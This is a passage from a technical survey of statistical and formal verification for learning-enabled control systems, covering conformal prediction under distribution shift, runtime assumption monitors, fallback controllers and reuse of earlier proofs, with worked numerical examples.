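Wu and colleagues accept that the guarantee can be no better than the generator, but argue that the method is useful whether verification succeeds or fails. If it fails, the verifier produces a counterexample image, which a person can inspect to see whether the classifier or the generator is at fault. A poor image also shows where the generator needs more training data. If verification succeeds, the generator represents a large class of images on which the classifier is reliable.

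The reply is convincing when verification finds a failure, but much less so when it succeeds. If the generator never produces dense fog, no counterexample will contain dense fog, and a successful proof leaves no counterexample to inspect. Wu and colleagues also cite a theorem that partly addresses this problem. If the generator's training loss is low enough, then with high probability some allowed z produces an image close to the real shifted one. The proof would still need a margin for the remaining difference, and the theorem covers only the kind of shift that the generator was trained on.

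### Bounds on the perception error

Such a margin is simplest when a network estimates the state and a separate controller chooses the action, as in the taxiing and braking tasks. A proof can then replace the camera and the perception network with the assumption that the estimate differs from the true state by at most ε. The estimate is then like the reading from the biased sensor, except that its error may change at every step. The proof does not need to model images, but someone has to find ε from images for which the true state is known.

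Suppose that in the running example the largest error on 999 test images is 1.2, which is also the largest error the invariant tolerates. If a new image comes from the same distribution, the probability that its error exceeds 1.2 is at most 1 in 1,000, by the same symmetry argument as for recorded runs. Over 50 decisions, the probability of at least one larger error is at most 5 per cent. Without wind, the vehicle therefore stays safe with probability at least 95 per cent.

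The same approach could close the gap left by a learned sensor model. Engineers would bound the difference between the policy's actions on real and generated images, rather than the error of the estimate, and treat that difference as another disturbance. In the running example, an action error of up to 1.2 moves the next state by at most 0.6, which the invariant allows. Waite and colleagues note that their measurements could provide statistical bounds of this kind, but leave using these bounds in a proof to future work.

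For some systems the bound would be too large to be useful. In the racing-car study, the steering error sometimes covered the full range of 30 degrees. A proof that allowed for an error of that size at every step would have to cover every possible steering command, and no policy could pass. Leaving out the rarest errors would make the bound smaller, but those could include the errors from the missing laser rays that caused the crashes.

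The probabilities also depend on where the test images come from. A policy's actions affect which states it reaches, so the images it sees in operation may differ from a sample spread evenly over all states. A bound measured on images from clear mornings does not apply in fog or at night, and a vehicle that may meet such conditions needs a way to detect unfamiliar images while it is running.

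## Shifts between probability distributions

A bound on perception error estimated from test images holds only with a stated probability. The same is true of many guarantees for policies whose plant or sensors are too complex to analyze exactly. Such a guarantee holds for a particular probability distribution over runs, so it may fail if runs in deployment follow a different one.

### Every state or most runs

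Most of the guarantees so far cover every starting state in X0 and every environment in E. A statistical guarantee has a different form:

a run from the distribution P is safe with probability at least 1 − ε.

Here P describes how often each starting state, gust and sensor error occurs. The policy with the narrow spike leaves the safe region only from an interval 0.001 wide near x = 0.9, so the guarantee for every state is false. But the statistical guarantee still holds for ε = 0.01 if starting states are spread evenly over [−1, 1], because 99.95 per cent of runs are then safe. The same policy fails on every run if every trip begins at a kerb where x = 0.9.

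Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, describe statistical verification as an efficient alternative to exhaustive methods, which have trouble with systems with learned components. Statistical verification needs only recorded or simulated runs, so it works without equations of motion and for networks of any size.

### Conformal prediction

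*Conformal prediction* is a simple way to get such a guarantee from recorded runs. Engineers first choose a *score*, a number that is higher the worse a run goes. For the running example with random gusts, it could be the largest |x| over five steps. They then record n *calibration runs*, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and take the score in position

p = (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.

A new run scores at most this value with probability at least 1 − ε. With 1,000 runs and ε = 0.05, p is 951. If the 951st smallest score is 1.08, a new run scores at most 1.08, and therefore stays within the limit of 1.2, with probability at least 95 per cent.

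This extends the symmetry argument for recorded runs. A new run from the same distribution is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, so it is among the lowest p with probability at least p/(n + 1). If p is larger than n, the data give no finite bound. For ε = 0.05, a finite bound requires at least 19 runs.

The distribution can have any shape and can be unknown. The runs only have to be *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Independent runs from a single distribution meet this condition.

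The 95 per cent is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new runs. For one fixed calibration set, the true probability may be higher or lower, and it follows a Beta distribution (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025, *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*). With 19 calibration runs, that probability falls below 90 per cent for about one calibration set in seven. With 1,000, it is almost always between 93 and 97 per cent.

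### Ambiguity sets and total variation

If deployment runs follow a distribution Q that differs from P, a new run is no longer equally likely to take any place in the ranking. *Robust conformal prediction* gives a guarantee for every Q in an *ambiguity set*. This set contains all distributions within a stated distance of P, much as an uncertainty set contains possible values of physical parameters.

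Many of the usual distances are *f-divergences*. For each outcome, one divides its probability under Q by its probability under P, applies a function f to the ratio, and averages the results under P. The function f(z) = |z − 1|/2 gives the *total variation distance*. Suppose strong gusts occur in 10 per cent of calibration runs and 13 per cent of deployment runs. The ratios are 1.3 for strong gusts and 0.967 for weak ones, f turns them into 0.15 and 0.0167, and the average is

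0.1 × 0.15 + 0.9 × 0.0167 = 0.03.

The total variation distance is also the largest difference between the probabilities of any one event under P and Q. Suppose the allowed failure rate is 0.05 and the distance is at most 0.03. If a score exceeds some value with probability 0.02 in calibration, it exceeds that value with probability at most 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.05 in deployment. It is therefore enough for the robust version to use the 0.98 quantile of the calibration scores instead of the 0.95 quantile.

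A finite sample requires a small correction, as before. Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024), in *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, give the corrected level for a shift of size τ as

(1 + 1/n)(1 − ε + τ).

With 1,000 runs and τ = 0.03, this is 0.98098, so the bound is the 981st score. The table shows how the requirement grows with the shift when the allowed failure rate is 0.05.

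| Shift τ | Quantile | Position among 1,000 scores | Fewest runs that give a bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 951 | 19 |
| 0.01 | 0.96 | 961 | 24 |
| 0.03 | 0.98 | 981 | 49 |
| 0.049 | 0.999 | 1,000 | 999 |
| 0.05 or more | None | None | No number is enough |

At a shift of 0.05, the ambiguity set includes an environment that makes one run in 20 crash and leaves the rest unchanged. Those crashes alone reach the maximum allowed failure rate, so calibration would have to show that the failure rate under P is exactly zero, which is impossible with a finite number of runs.

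### Other distances

The choice of distance determines which new events the guarantee allows for. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* uses f(z) = z log z and is infinite if Q allows an event that is impossible under P. A limit on this divergence therefore excludes an obstacle that could never appear in the calibration runs, whereas a total variation limit of 0.03 includes environments where such an obstacle appears in 3 per cent of runs. A Kullback–Leibler limit never makes a guarantee impossible, but it can require a very high quantile. For an allowed failure rate of 0.05, a limit of 0.1 requires roughly the 0.997 quantile.

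The *Wasserstein distance*, which is not an f-divergence, measures how far probability has to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. It suits small changes that affect every run. For example, if worn tyres raise each score by 0.003, the Wasserstein distance between the old and new scores is only 0.003, whereas the total variation distance can be 1 when the scores take a few separate values.

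Suppose the score in the running example exceeds 1.1 with probability 0.02 in calibration, and the Wasserstein distance is at most 0.003. At most 3 per cent of runs can have moved by more than 0.1, because 0.03 × 0.1 = 0.003. In deployment, the score therefore exceeds 1.2 with probability at most 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.05.

### Reachable sets from a shifted simulator

In 2024, Hashemi and colleagues combined robust conformal prediction with reachability analysis for systems that engineers can simulate but not describe with usable equations. They trained a network to predict a whole trajectory from its starting state. They then used a network verifier to compute a set containing the predictions for all starting states, and widened that set by a calibrated bound on the prediction error.

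Each run gets a single score, its largest scaled prediction error over all state variables and time steps. An earlier method calibrated every variable separately at every step. For a quadcopter with 12 state variables and 100 steps, it had to divide the allowed failure rate among 1,200 calibrations. It would have needed at least 24 million calibration runs to give a 99.99 per cent guarantee, while the single-score method gave that guarantee with 20,000.

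To test the method under a shift, the researchers increased the simulator's random noise and treated the noisier simulator as the real system. They measured how often the prediction error stayed within its bound, with and without the correction for the shift. The oscillator is an unstable system with two state variables.

| System | Largest shift allowed for | Guaranteed | Measured, with correction | Measured, without |
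|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 0.15 | 80% | 88.6% | 70.9% |
| Quadcopter | 0.25 | 70% | 80.5% | 49.6% |
| Oscillator | 0.225 | 77% | 95.9% | 55.7% |

Without the correction, coverage fell short of the target by 9, 20 and 21 percentage points. The actual shifts were about 0.14, 0.24 and 0.21, so the loss in the last two rows was close to the theoretical maximum. The correction is therefore not overly conservative, at least for this kind of shift.

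For the quadcopter, however, the final reachable sets contained all the test runs even without the correction. Those sets were loose enough to contain even runs whose errors exceeded the calibrated bound. For the oscillator, the sets contained 96 per cent of runs with the correction and 57 per cent without it.

### Where the size of the shift comes from

In these experiments, the researchers could use a correct limit on the shift because they had created the shift themselves. They checked its size by comparing 300,000 trajectories from the original and altered simulators, 30 times as many as they used for calibration. Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that the size of a shift is usually unknown in advance and say that engineers can estimate it from data.

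Estimating the shift requires runs from deployment, and those runs could give a guarantee directly. With 19 of them, ordinary conformal prediction gives a 95 per cent bound that needs no correction for shift. Estimating the shift can take far more, because the total variation distance is the largest difference in probability over all events, and estimating the probability of even one event to within 0.01 can take about 10,000 runs. If enough deployment data exist to measure the shift, the correction is usually unnecessary.

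One argument for measuring the shift anyway is that a limit on the distance between trajectory distributions covers every property of the trajectories, whereas direct calibration covers one score at a time. However, this distance is much harder to estimate for long trajectories than for a single score.

The method may be better used to find the largest shift under which a guarantee still holds. If a thousand failure-free runs have put the simulator's failure rate below 0.3 per cent, the failure rate in deployment stays below 5 per cent as long as the total variation distance is at most 0.047. This gives engineers a definite number to debate, as Julian and Kochenderfer's widened pilot limits did, but it doesn't show that the real shift is within that limit.

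### A family of distributions chosen in advance

*Distributionally Robust Statistical Verification with Imprecise Neural Networks* (Dutta, Caprio and colleagues, 2023; later published at a 2025 control conference) presents a method intended to avoid estimating the shift. The researchers train three small networks to predict a policy's average reward from its starting state. The lowest and highest predictions form an interval, and a wide interval marks starting states about which the data provide little information. A network verifier finds the state where the interval is widest, and the researchers simulate 200 runs near it and retrain the networks. After 20 rounds, the verifier computes the lowest predicted reward over the regions explored.

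The guarantee covers every distribution of starting states of the form

(1 − α)P + αQ,

where P is a mixture of even distributions over the explored regions, Q is any distribution at all, and α is a number between 0 and 1. With the settings in the experiments, the reward lies in a slightly widened interval with probability at least 95 per cent under every such distribution.

Dutta and colleagues consider it a key advantage that users don't need a precise idea of the shift beforehand. But users still set the size of the family by choosing α, and the guarantee assumes that the deployment distribution belongs to that family. The proof also assumes that training has found the exact minimum of a loss defined by the worst distribution in the family, which training on 4,200 simulated runs does not establish.

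The experiments covered ten simulated robots with 4 to 47 state variables. When the researchers drew test states evenly from the whole starting region, the new intervals contained the reward at least 99 per cent of the time on every task. Ordinary conformal prediction fell below its 95 per cent target on six tasks, which Dutta and colleagues attribute to the shift. But its average coverage over the ten tasks was 94.8 per cent with the shift and 94.7 per cent without it, so this shift was too mild to be much of a test.

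Robust conformal prediction with a radius of 0.02 also reached 95 per cent on all ten tasks, with narrower intervals on seven. For the inverted pendulum, the new intervals were 35 times as wide. Most of that width comes from a fixed allowance of 0.02 on each side, which is large for a task where the reward hardly varies.

Another approach uses partial knowledge of the probabilities instead of samples. Suppose each of two sensors fails with probability 0.02, but it is unknown whether they tend to fail together. The probability that at least one fails is then between 0.02 and 0.04. *Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification* (Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot, 2026) carries such information through a network layer by layer. This gives upper and lower bounds on the probability of a safe output that hold for every distribution consistent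 with the information. The method analyzes only the network, without a plant.

### Statistical verification before real flights

Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, make statistical verification part of training. Their program trains a policy on a small region of starting states, then simulates random runs from that region and adds every failure to the training set. The policy passes when there is 99 per cent confidence that it fails in at most 1 per cent of simulated scenarios. The program then enlarges the region and repeats the process. In principle, 459 independent runs without a failure are enough to pass, because 0.99⁴⁵⁹ is just below 0.01.

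The verified regions had 6.14 times the volume of the initial ones for a cart-pole and 224 times the volume for a quadrotor. Because the cart-pole has four state variables and the quadrotor has 12, both factors correspond to an average increase of about 57 per cent along each axis. The initial regions come from a proof that covers every state of a simplified linear model, whereas the guarantee for the larger ones allows failures in 1 per cent of scenarios in a more realistic simulator.

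The meaning of 1 per cent depends on how the program samples starting states. It draws them evenly from a 12-dimensional ellipsoid, which has nearly all its volume close to the surface. The inner part, extending 68 per cent of the way from the centre to the surface, contains only 1 per cent of the volume. A drone that usually starts close to hovering would begin almost every flight in a part of the region that the tests rarely sampled. The risk here is probably small, since runs that start further out pass through the middle on their way to hovering.

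On real hardware, the final policies balanced the cart-pole and flew the quadrotor through its waypoints, even with a large fan blowing at them. The linear controller failed on the quadrotor when the fan was on. These results are encouraging but can't show that verification predicts success, because Curcio and colleagues ran only policies that had passed some form of verification. Two quadrotor policies from the first stage of training had also passed verification for the small initial region, but both failed to complete the course in the drone manufacturer's simulator. The course may have taken them outside that region. The researchers leave it to future work to connect statistical verification more closely to real-world guarantees.

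### A new policy shifts its own distribution

A change of policy can invalidate calibration data even if the environment stays the same. Suppose the vehicle in the running example has a gain of 0.7 instead of the modelled 0.5, so the model's error at each step is 0.2u. Under the policy u = −x, with |x| at most 1, the error never exceeds 0.2. If engineers measure the error under this policy and then switch to u = −2x, it can reach 0.4 at the first step.

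In *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (2026), Lippi analyzes this effect for networks trained on recorded data and then put into the control loop. A balancing robot would fall over without control, so a conventional controller has to run while engineers collect the data. Once the network takes part in control, the robot visits different states, where the network may be less accurate. Also, if the conventional controller holds the robot very still, the data vary little, and the network can learn little from them about larger movements. Lippi proposes to keep training the network slowly during operation. In simulations of a nonlinear oscillator, this limited the drift that occurred with a fixed network. But every update creates a new policy that earlier proofs do not cover.

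The problem is especially awkward for controllers that use conformal prediction to set a safety margin. The margin determines how the controller acts, its actions determine which states the system visits, and those states determine the model errors the margin must cover. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a margin makes a safe system unsafe. The state x must not fall below 0. In the model, x changes at rate u, but its true rate is −(1 + x)u, so the model has the direction wrong.

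The calibration runs last 2 seconds and use the constant action u = −0.3. In the true system, this action raises x, so every run is safe. The model error is at most about 1.34 in 90 per cent of runs. A controller that allows for an error of this size chooses a large positive u, which raises x in the model but lowers it in the true system, where x falls below 0 in every run. The model error also exceeds 1.34 in every run, so the bound's coverage drops from 90 per cent under the calibration policy to zero under the new one.

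Tabbara and colleagues deal with the problem by calibrating twice. Their system normally follows an ordinary controller and switches to a learned safe policy when danger is near. The first calibration sets the rule for when to switch. They acknowledge that switching changes the distribution of states, so they fix the rule, collect new runs with it and calibrate again. The final guarantee therefore applies to the policy that will operate. If that guarantee is too weak, changing the rule requires another set of runs.

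Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues instead limit how much each update can change the errors. They run the current policy, with margin r, and compute a conformal bound q on its model error. The next margin r′ must satisfy

r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|,

where κ limits how much the model error can grow for each unit of change in the margin. If r = 2.75, q = 2.40 and κ = 0.3, the smallest valid choice is r′ = 2.48. Simply adopting 2.40 would ignore the effect of the change itself. The researchers prove that every new policy is safe with the required probability, and that the margins settle near a fixed value if κ is below one third.

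They tested the method on a simulated vehicle that crosses a maze of 17 obstacles, with 200 calibration runs for each update. The margin was meant to cover the model error in 90 per cent of runs.

| Method | Runs in which the margin covered the model error |
|---|---|
| Calibrate once | 66.8% |
| Recalibrate each time, ignoring the effect of the update | 87.2% |
| Limit the effect of each update | 99.8% |

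The experiment shows that a policy change can break an error bound in realistic conditions. All three methods avoided every collision, so it does not show that the change made this vehicle unsafe.

The value of κ is the hardest part to justify. The value given by the general formula grows exponentially with run length, so it may be far above one third for long runs. The researchers suggest estimating κ from data, though this lowers confidence somewhat. The method also assumes that the true dynamics and the distribution of starting states stay fixed, so it covers only shifts that the policy causes. For shifts in the environment, the researchers note that methods based on f-divergences or the Wasserstein distance require exact knowledge of the ambiguity set.

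### Rare failures within a small distance

A shift can be harmful even when the distance between the two distributions is small. Suppose a crash occurs in one run in a million during calibration and one in a thousand during deployment. The crash rate has risen a thousandfold, but if nothing else changes, the total variation distance is only about 0.001 and the Kullback–Leibler divergence about 0.006. Both measures depend on how the probabilities of outcomes change, not on how much harm each outcome does.

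The Wasserstein distance depends on how far outcomes move, but it averages this movement over all runs. If one vehicle in a thousand ends up 3 metres off course, the distance is 0.003 metres. It is also 0.003 metres if every vehicle drifts by 3 millimetres, which nobody would notice.

The highway-driving network, for example, never crashed in ordinary simulated traffic but almost always crashed when the car ahead braked hard and the network's own car had weak brakes. If those conditions arose in one encounter in a thousand, the total variation distance from ordinary traffic would be about 0.001. A guarantee that allows a 5 per cent failure rate would still hold, but a fleet with 10,000 encounters a day would crash about ten times a day.

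Such a shift is also hard to notice, since it takes about 3,000 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one of these crashes. Lowering the allowed failure rate to one in a million would help in principle, but conformal prediction would then need at least 999,999 calibration runs, and a total variation shift of one in a million would make a guarantee impossible. A proof that covers every case avoids this problem for dangers that engineers can name, such as an emergency stop ahead, because it does not depend on how often they occur.

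## Checking the assumptions during operation and renewing the proof

A vehicle in service can measure things that engineers could only assume when they wrote the proof, such as how hard the car ahead is braking. An *assumption monitor* uses these measurements to check whether the proof's assumptions about the environment still hold. If they don't, the vehicle can switch to a simpler way of driving while engineers look for a new proof.

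### Turning premises into tests

Each of the five premises that connect a proof to a deployed system suggests a test, and each test has a blind spot.

| Premise | Test during operation | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Is the state in X0 when the policy takes over? | Errors in the measured state |
| Dynamics | Could the model have produced the last step? | A wrong model that fits recent steps |
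| Observations | Do two sensors agree? | A fault that affects both |
| Other agents | Has the other car kept to its assumed limits? | What it does next |
| Timing | Did the last command arrive on time? | A delay after the point of measurement |

Suppose the proof for the running example assumes a gain of 0.5 and disturbances of at most 0.3. After each step, a monitor for the dynamics premise computes the disturbance that would explain the step:

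r = x(k+1) − x(k) − 0.5u(k).

If |r| exceeds 0.3, no disturbance allowed by the proof could have produced the step. With a gain of 2.2, a vehicle at 0.5 moves to −0.6 instead of 0.25, so r is −0.85 and the monitor raises an alarm. But a vehicle at 0.1 moves to −0.12, and r is only −0.17, which a gust could have caused. Without wind, each overshoot is larger than the last, and the alarm comes at the fifth step, when the vehicle is about 0.25 from the middle of the lane. A silent monitor therefore shows only that every step so far is consistent with the model, not that the model is right.

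If sensor noise can make each position reading wrong by 0.05, r may be wrong by 0.1. With a threshold of 0.4, there are no alarms while disturbances stay below 0.3, but a disturbance of up to 0.5 can go undetected. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 ensures that everything above 0.3 is detected, but a harmless disturbance of 0.1 may also trigger an alarm. A proof with a wider bound avoids this trade-off. The region |x| ≤ 1.2 is invariant for disturbances up to 0.6, which includes any that the 0.4 threshold can miss, so that threshold is good enough.

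Some failures leave no trace in the data. If the position sensor reads b too high, the true state moves from x to 0.5x − 0.5b, and the next reading is

0.5x − 0.5b + b = 0.5(x + b),

which is exactly half the previous reading, as the model predicts. The monitor therefore raises no alarm, even if the bias is large enough to take the vehicle out of the safe region. Only a second source of information, such as a camera or a map, could reveal the error.

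### Combining uncertain monitors

Often a monitor can give only a probability that an assumption holds. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) starts from a proof with explicit assumptions and builds a monitor for each. It then *calibrates* the monitors on recorded runs, so that an assumption holds in about 80 per cent of the moments when its monitor gives a confidence of 80 per cent. Finally, it combines the confidences. If safety requires two assumptions, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.8, the simplest combination is their product, 0.72.

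The product is exact if the assumptions are independent. If they are not, the true probability can be anywhere between 0.7 and 0.8, so dependence matters little at high confidence. Calibration errors can matter more. If each monitor may be off by 0.1, the paper's theorem guarantees only 64 per cent when the combined reported confidence is 90 per cent.

The combined figure is a cautious estimate of safety because the proof guarantees safety in every run where the assumptions hold, and the system may also be safe when they fail. If that happened often, most alarms would be false. In the two simulated case studies, the system was still safe after an assumption failed only 18 per cent of the time in one and 6 per cent in the other.

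The first case study uses the underpowered car that has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The proof assumed the gentler of two slopes, and each run used one of the two at random. One monitor tested whether the last six observations fitted the verified model, and the other estimated whether the starting position and sensor noise lay in the verified region. In the second study, an underwater vehicle had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline, and in a third of the runs a fin could jam. The table shows how well each monitor separated safe from unsafe moments. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

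| Monitor | Car on the hill | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| State only | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Model only | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Product of the two | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Bayesian combination | 0.76 | 0.92 |

Combining the monitors helped in both studies. The Bayesian version needs recordings of both monitors running together, whereas separate teams can develop the parts of the product version. But a monitor with a score of 0.78 ranks a safe and an unsafe moment in the wrong order about one time in five.

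Ruchkin and colleagues also tried to make the monitors more cautious by penalising overconfidence during calibration. This worked for the underwater vehicle. For the car, the model monitor became more cautious on average but less so in its most confident reports, where an error is most dangerous. They suggest using the monitors' confidence as an early warning, not as the final test of safety. They calibrated and tested the monitors on runs with the same kinds of fault, so the scores are weak evidence of how the monitors would handle a fault that nobody has recorded.

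### Deriving the assumption from the rest of the system

The requirements on a camera-based policy's perception network are hard even to write down. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) computes them from the rest of the system. Its example is a taxiing aircraft whose 24-layer network estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading. The analysis leaves out the camera and network and lets the estimates take any values. It then works backwards from the unsafe states to find the *weakest assumption*, which permits every sequence of estimates that keeps the aircraft safe and no others.

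In the smallest version, the model divides the taxiway into three strips and the heading into three ranges. The controller and aircraft together have 99 states, but the assumption has only seven, one for each safe combination of strip and heading that the modelled aircraft can reach. The monitor receives only the estimates, because the true position may be unavailable in operation. But the estimates determine the commands, and the commands determine how the modelled aircraft moves. The monitor therefore uses a form of dead reckoning, and it stops the aircraft when the next command would take it off the taxiway or turn it too far.

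With 101 strips, the assumption has 301 states and took 82 seconds to compute. It holds however the weather or lighting changes the images, which no learned model of a camera can guarantee. But it relies completely on the dynamics model and the known starting state. If the real aircraft turns less sharply than the model predicts, the calculated position drifts from the true one and the monitor won't detect the error.

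How often the monitor intervenes depends on the network. Păsăreanu and colleagues measured errors on 11,108 images and calculated the probability of an alarm for two networks. The probability approaches 1 as the taxiing time grows, but more slowly for the more accurate network. In the model, every alarm is correct because a violation would follow if the monitor did not intervene. In reality, some alarms would be unnecessary because each of the three strips is more than 5 metres wide.

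The same calculation can also produce requirements for training. For example, when the aircraft is in the right-hand strip and pointing right, three of the nine possible estimates are acceptable. The network may make mistakes there, provided they don't lead to a dangerous command.

### Predicting a violation

A monitor can also try to predict the violation itself. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, use *signal temporal logic*, a language for rules about when things must happen. Under one of their rules, whenever a simulated car strays more than 1.25 from the lane centre, it has 5 seconds to begin a 5-second period within that distance. Each run has a margin, which is positive if the run obeys the rule. For the rule "|x| never exceeds 1.2", the margin is 1.2 minus the largest |x|.

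A network predicts the rest of the run from what has happened so far, and the monitor computes the safety margin of the predicted run. Conformal prediction on recorded runs gives a number C such that the predicted margin exceeds the actual margin by more than C in at most 5 per cent of runs. The monitor reports "safe" only if the predicted margin exceeds C.

A simulated F-16 fighter had to stay above 750 metres for the next 2 seconds. The experiment used 5,680 calibration runs and 100 test runs. The error stayed below C in 96 of the test runs, and no "safe" verdict was wrong. For a car trained by imitation, with 200 calibration runs, one verdict in 100 tests was wrong.

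A second version of the method bounds the error at each future moment separately, so an engineer can see which part of a rule is at risk of being violated. Because this version divides the allowed failure rate among 200 moments, it needs at least 3,999 calibration runs.

The 5 per cent is a share of all runs, not of the runs that the monitor calls safe. If the monitor declared only a tenth of runs safe, half of those verdicts could be wrong without breaking the guarantee. The guarantee also assumes that deployment runs follow the calibration distribution, so it fails under the shifts that a monitor should catch. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) uses robust conformal prediction instead, which again requires a known limit on the shift.

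### Verifying a certificate a few seconds ahead

Verifying a neural barrier certificate over its whole region can take too long, and the system will never enter most of it. A grid with 100 points along each of six axes has 10¹² points, while a grid along a single path might need only 100. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) therefore verify the certificate during operation, and only near the current state.

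At each step, the monitor encloses all the states that the system could reach within a lookahead period, given the limits on its controls. If the enclosure contains no unsafe states, the monitor does no further checks at that step. Otherwise, it checks the certificate's conditions on the part of the boundary that lies inside the enclosure. The same neurons are active throughout each piece of the boundary, so each check is a small set of linear inequalities.

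The lookahead has to allow for the time that checking takes. Suppose a fail-safe manoeuvre needs 5 seconds' warning and a new measurement arrives every 0.1 seconds. A check that starts now may finish just before the next measurement, and the system must rely on its result until the following check finishes, almost 0.2 seconds from now. Each check must therefore look 5.2 seconds ahead and take less than 0.1 seconds. Henzinger and colleagues prove that the warning comes in time under these conditions.

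The test case was a simulated satellite approaching another, with six state variables. A conventional verifier proved two small certificates in 50 and 253 seconds, disproved a larger one in 6 seconds, and ran out of time on another after two hours. The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average and found violations in both the disproved certificate and the one the verifier had not finished checking. It gave warnings about the disproved certificate in 5 of 323 runs with a 4-second lookahead, and in 181 with a 20-second lookahead. The longer lookahead reaches more of the faulty boundary, including parts that the satellite might never have visited.

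The theorem requires every check to finish on time, and an average of 16 milliseconds does not establish that. The method also predicts future states with the original model. In the running example, the lookahead uses a gain of 0.5 and no wind, so it predicts that the vehicle will move from 1 to 0.5, when a gain of 2.2 would take it to −1.2. This monitor detects a faulty certificate, but a second monitor that checks the model is needed to detect a changed environment.

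### Switching to a fallback

An alarm is useful only if the system can do something safer. In the *Simplex architecture*, a simpler controller takes over when the monitor raises an alarm. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority, since the learned controller proposes actions but its authority over the machine depends on the monitor. A milder response is to restrict the policy's actions. The shield in the highway study did this and prevented every crash in the tests.

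The running example shows when switching works. The fallback steers half as hard as the original policy, with u = −0.5x. For gusts up to 0.3, it keeps the vehicle within 1.2 of the middle for any gain from 0.5 to 3.5, while the original policy does so for gains from 0.25 to 1.75. If the vehicle starts within 0.75 of the middle and the gain is 0.5, as modelled, the original policy keeps it within 0.75, since 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.3 = 0.675.

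Now the gain jumps to 2.2. The next step ends at most

1.2 × 0.75 + 0.3 = 1.2

from the middle, which is just inside the limit. If the monitor raises an alarm, the fallback takes over in a region where its own proof holds. If the monitor stays silent, the verified model allows the step, so the vehicle is still within 0.75 and the argument starts again. The policy and fallback together are therefore safe at a gain of 2.2, although the policy alone is not.

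This argument depends on three conditions, and each can fail:

- The alarm must come early enough. A monitor that needed two faulty steps, rather than one, could let the vehicle reach 1.74. The monitor for the car on the hill used six observations.
- The system must be in a state from which the fallback is safe. From 0.9, the first faulty step could already end at 1.38. The policy therefore has to keep more distance from the limit than its own proof requires.
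- The fallback's proof must survive the shift. If the gain drops to 0.3, the monitor may raise an alarm although the original policy is still safe. The gentler fallback is then too weak, and a few gusts from the same side push the vehicle out.

The third condition is the easiest to overlook, because one cause can disable both controllers. Ice on the road may invalidate a driving policy's model, and it also weakens the emergency braking that is supposed to replace the policy. Some systems have no obvious fallback; an aircraft, for instance, cannot stop in the air. Prebet and colleagues give the lack of an obvious fallback as a reason to verify the network before deployment instead of relying on a monitor.

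A monitor that makes ten checks a second and raises a false alarm once in 10,000 checks interrupts the policy about every 17 minutes. If the fallback is an emergency stop, these interruptions are dangerous in traffic. Waiting for several suspicious steps in a row reduces false alarms but leaves less time for the fallback to work.

Training can make interventions rarer. In *Towards Verification-Driven Control Reinforcement Learning*, Mitsch proposes building the monitor's conditions into the reward so that the policy learns to stay within them. ModelPlex conditions suit this purpose because the difficult reasoning happens in advance, and evaluating a condition on live measurements takes little computation. Mitsch says it is still an open challenge to detect when safety margins are becoming thin after a move from simulator to reality.

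### Reusing the old proof

After a shift or an update to the policy, engineers need a new proof, but they may be able to reuse work from the old one. The old proof still applies if the input region has shrunk, and parts of it may still be usable if the region has grown.

Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, save the bounds that the first proof computed for every layer. Since that proof covers all values within the bounds, a larger input region is safe if its values fall inside the saved bounds at some layer. In one of their examples, two inputs range over [−1, 1] and the saved upper bound for a neuron in the second layer is 12. When the ranges grow to [−1, 1.1], interval propagation gives a bound of 12.4, which exceeds the saved one, but an exact solver finds that the true maximum is 6.2. The rest of the old proof therefore still applies, and the solver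 has to analyze only two layers. The first proof's loose bounds help here because they leave room for the input region to grow.

A test based on a Lipschitz constant takes even less computation. Suppose the outputs must stay between −10 and 10, the old inputs give outputs between 1 and 8, and the output changes by at most 100 times any change in the input. If every new input is within 0.02 of an old one, the outputs change by at most 2. They therefore stay between −1 and 10, and the property still holds.

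For a fine-tuned network, Cheng and Yan check that each new layer still maps the saved bounds of one layer into those of the next. These checks are independent, so they can run in parallel. Cheng and Yan tried both methods on a one-tenth-scale car that follows a lane by camera. When images on the track produced values outside the verified range, they enlarged the range and verified the network again.

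| Change | Time for the new proof, as a share of the original |
|---|---|
| Larger input region | 0.16 to 5.3% |
| Fine-tuned network | 4.2 to 38% |

The figures for fine-tuning count only the longest of the parallel checks, so the saving in total computation is smaller. The study covered four networks, left out their convolutional layers and proved a property of the network alone, without the car. In the worst case, the first layer breaks its saved bounds and none of the earlier proof can be reused. For a two-hour proof, savings like those in the first row would leave between 12 seconds and about 6 minutes of work, which is fast enough for a software update but too slow for a moving car.

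*Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) suggests verifying a slightly larger region than necessary, so that small later shifts need no new computation. Enlarging the region also loosens the bounds, so the original proof can fail if the region is too large.

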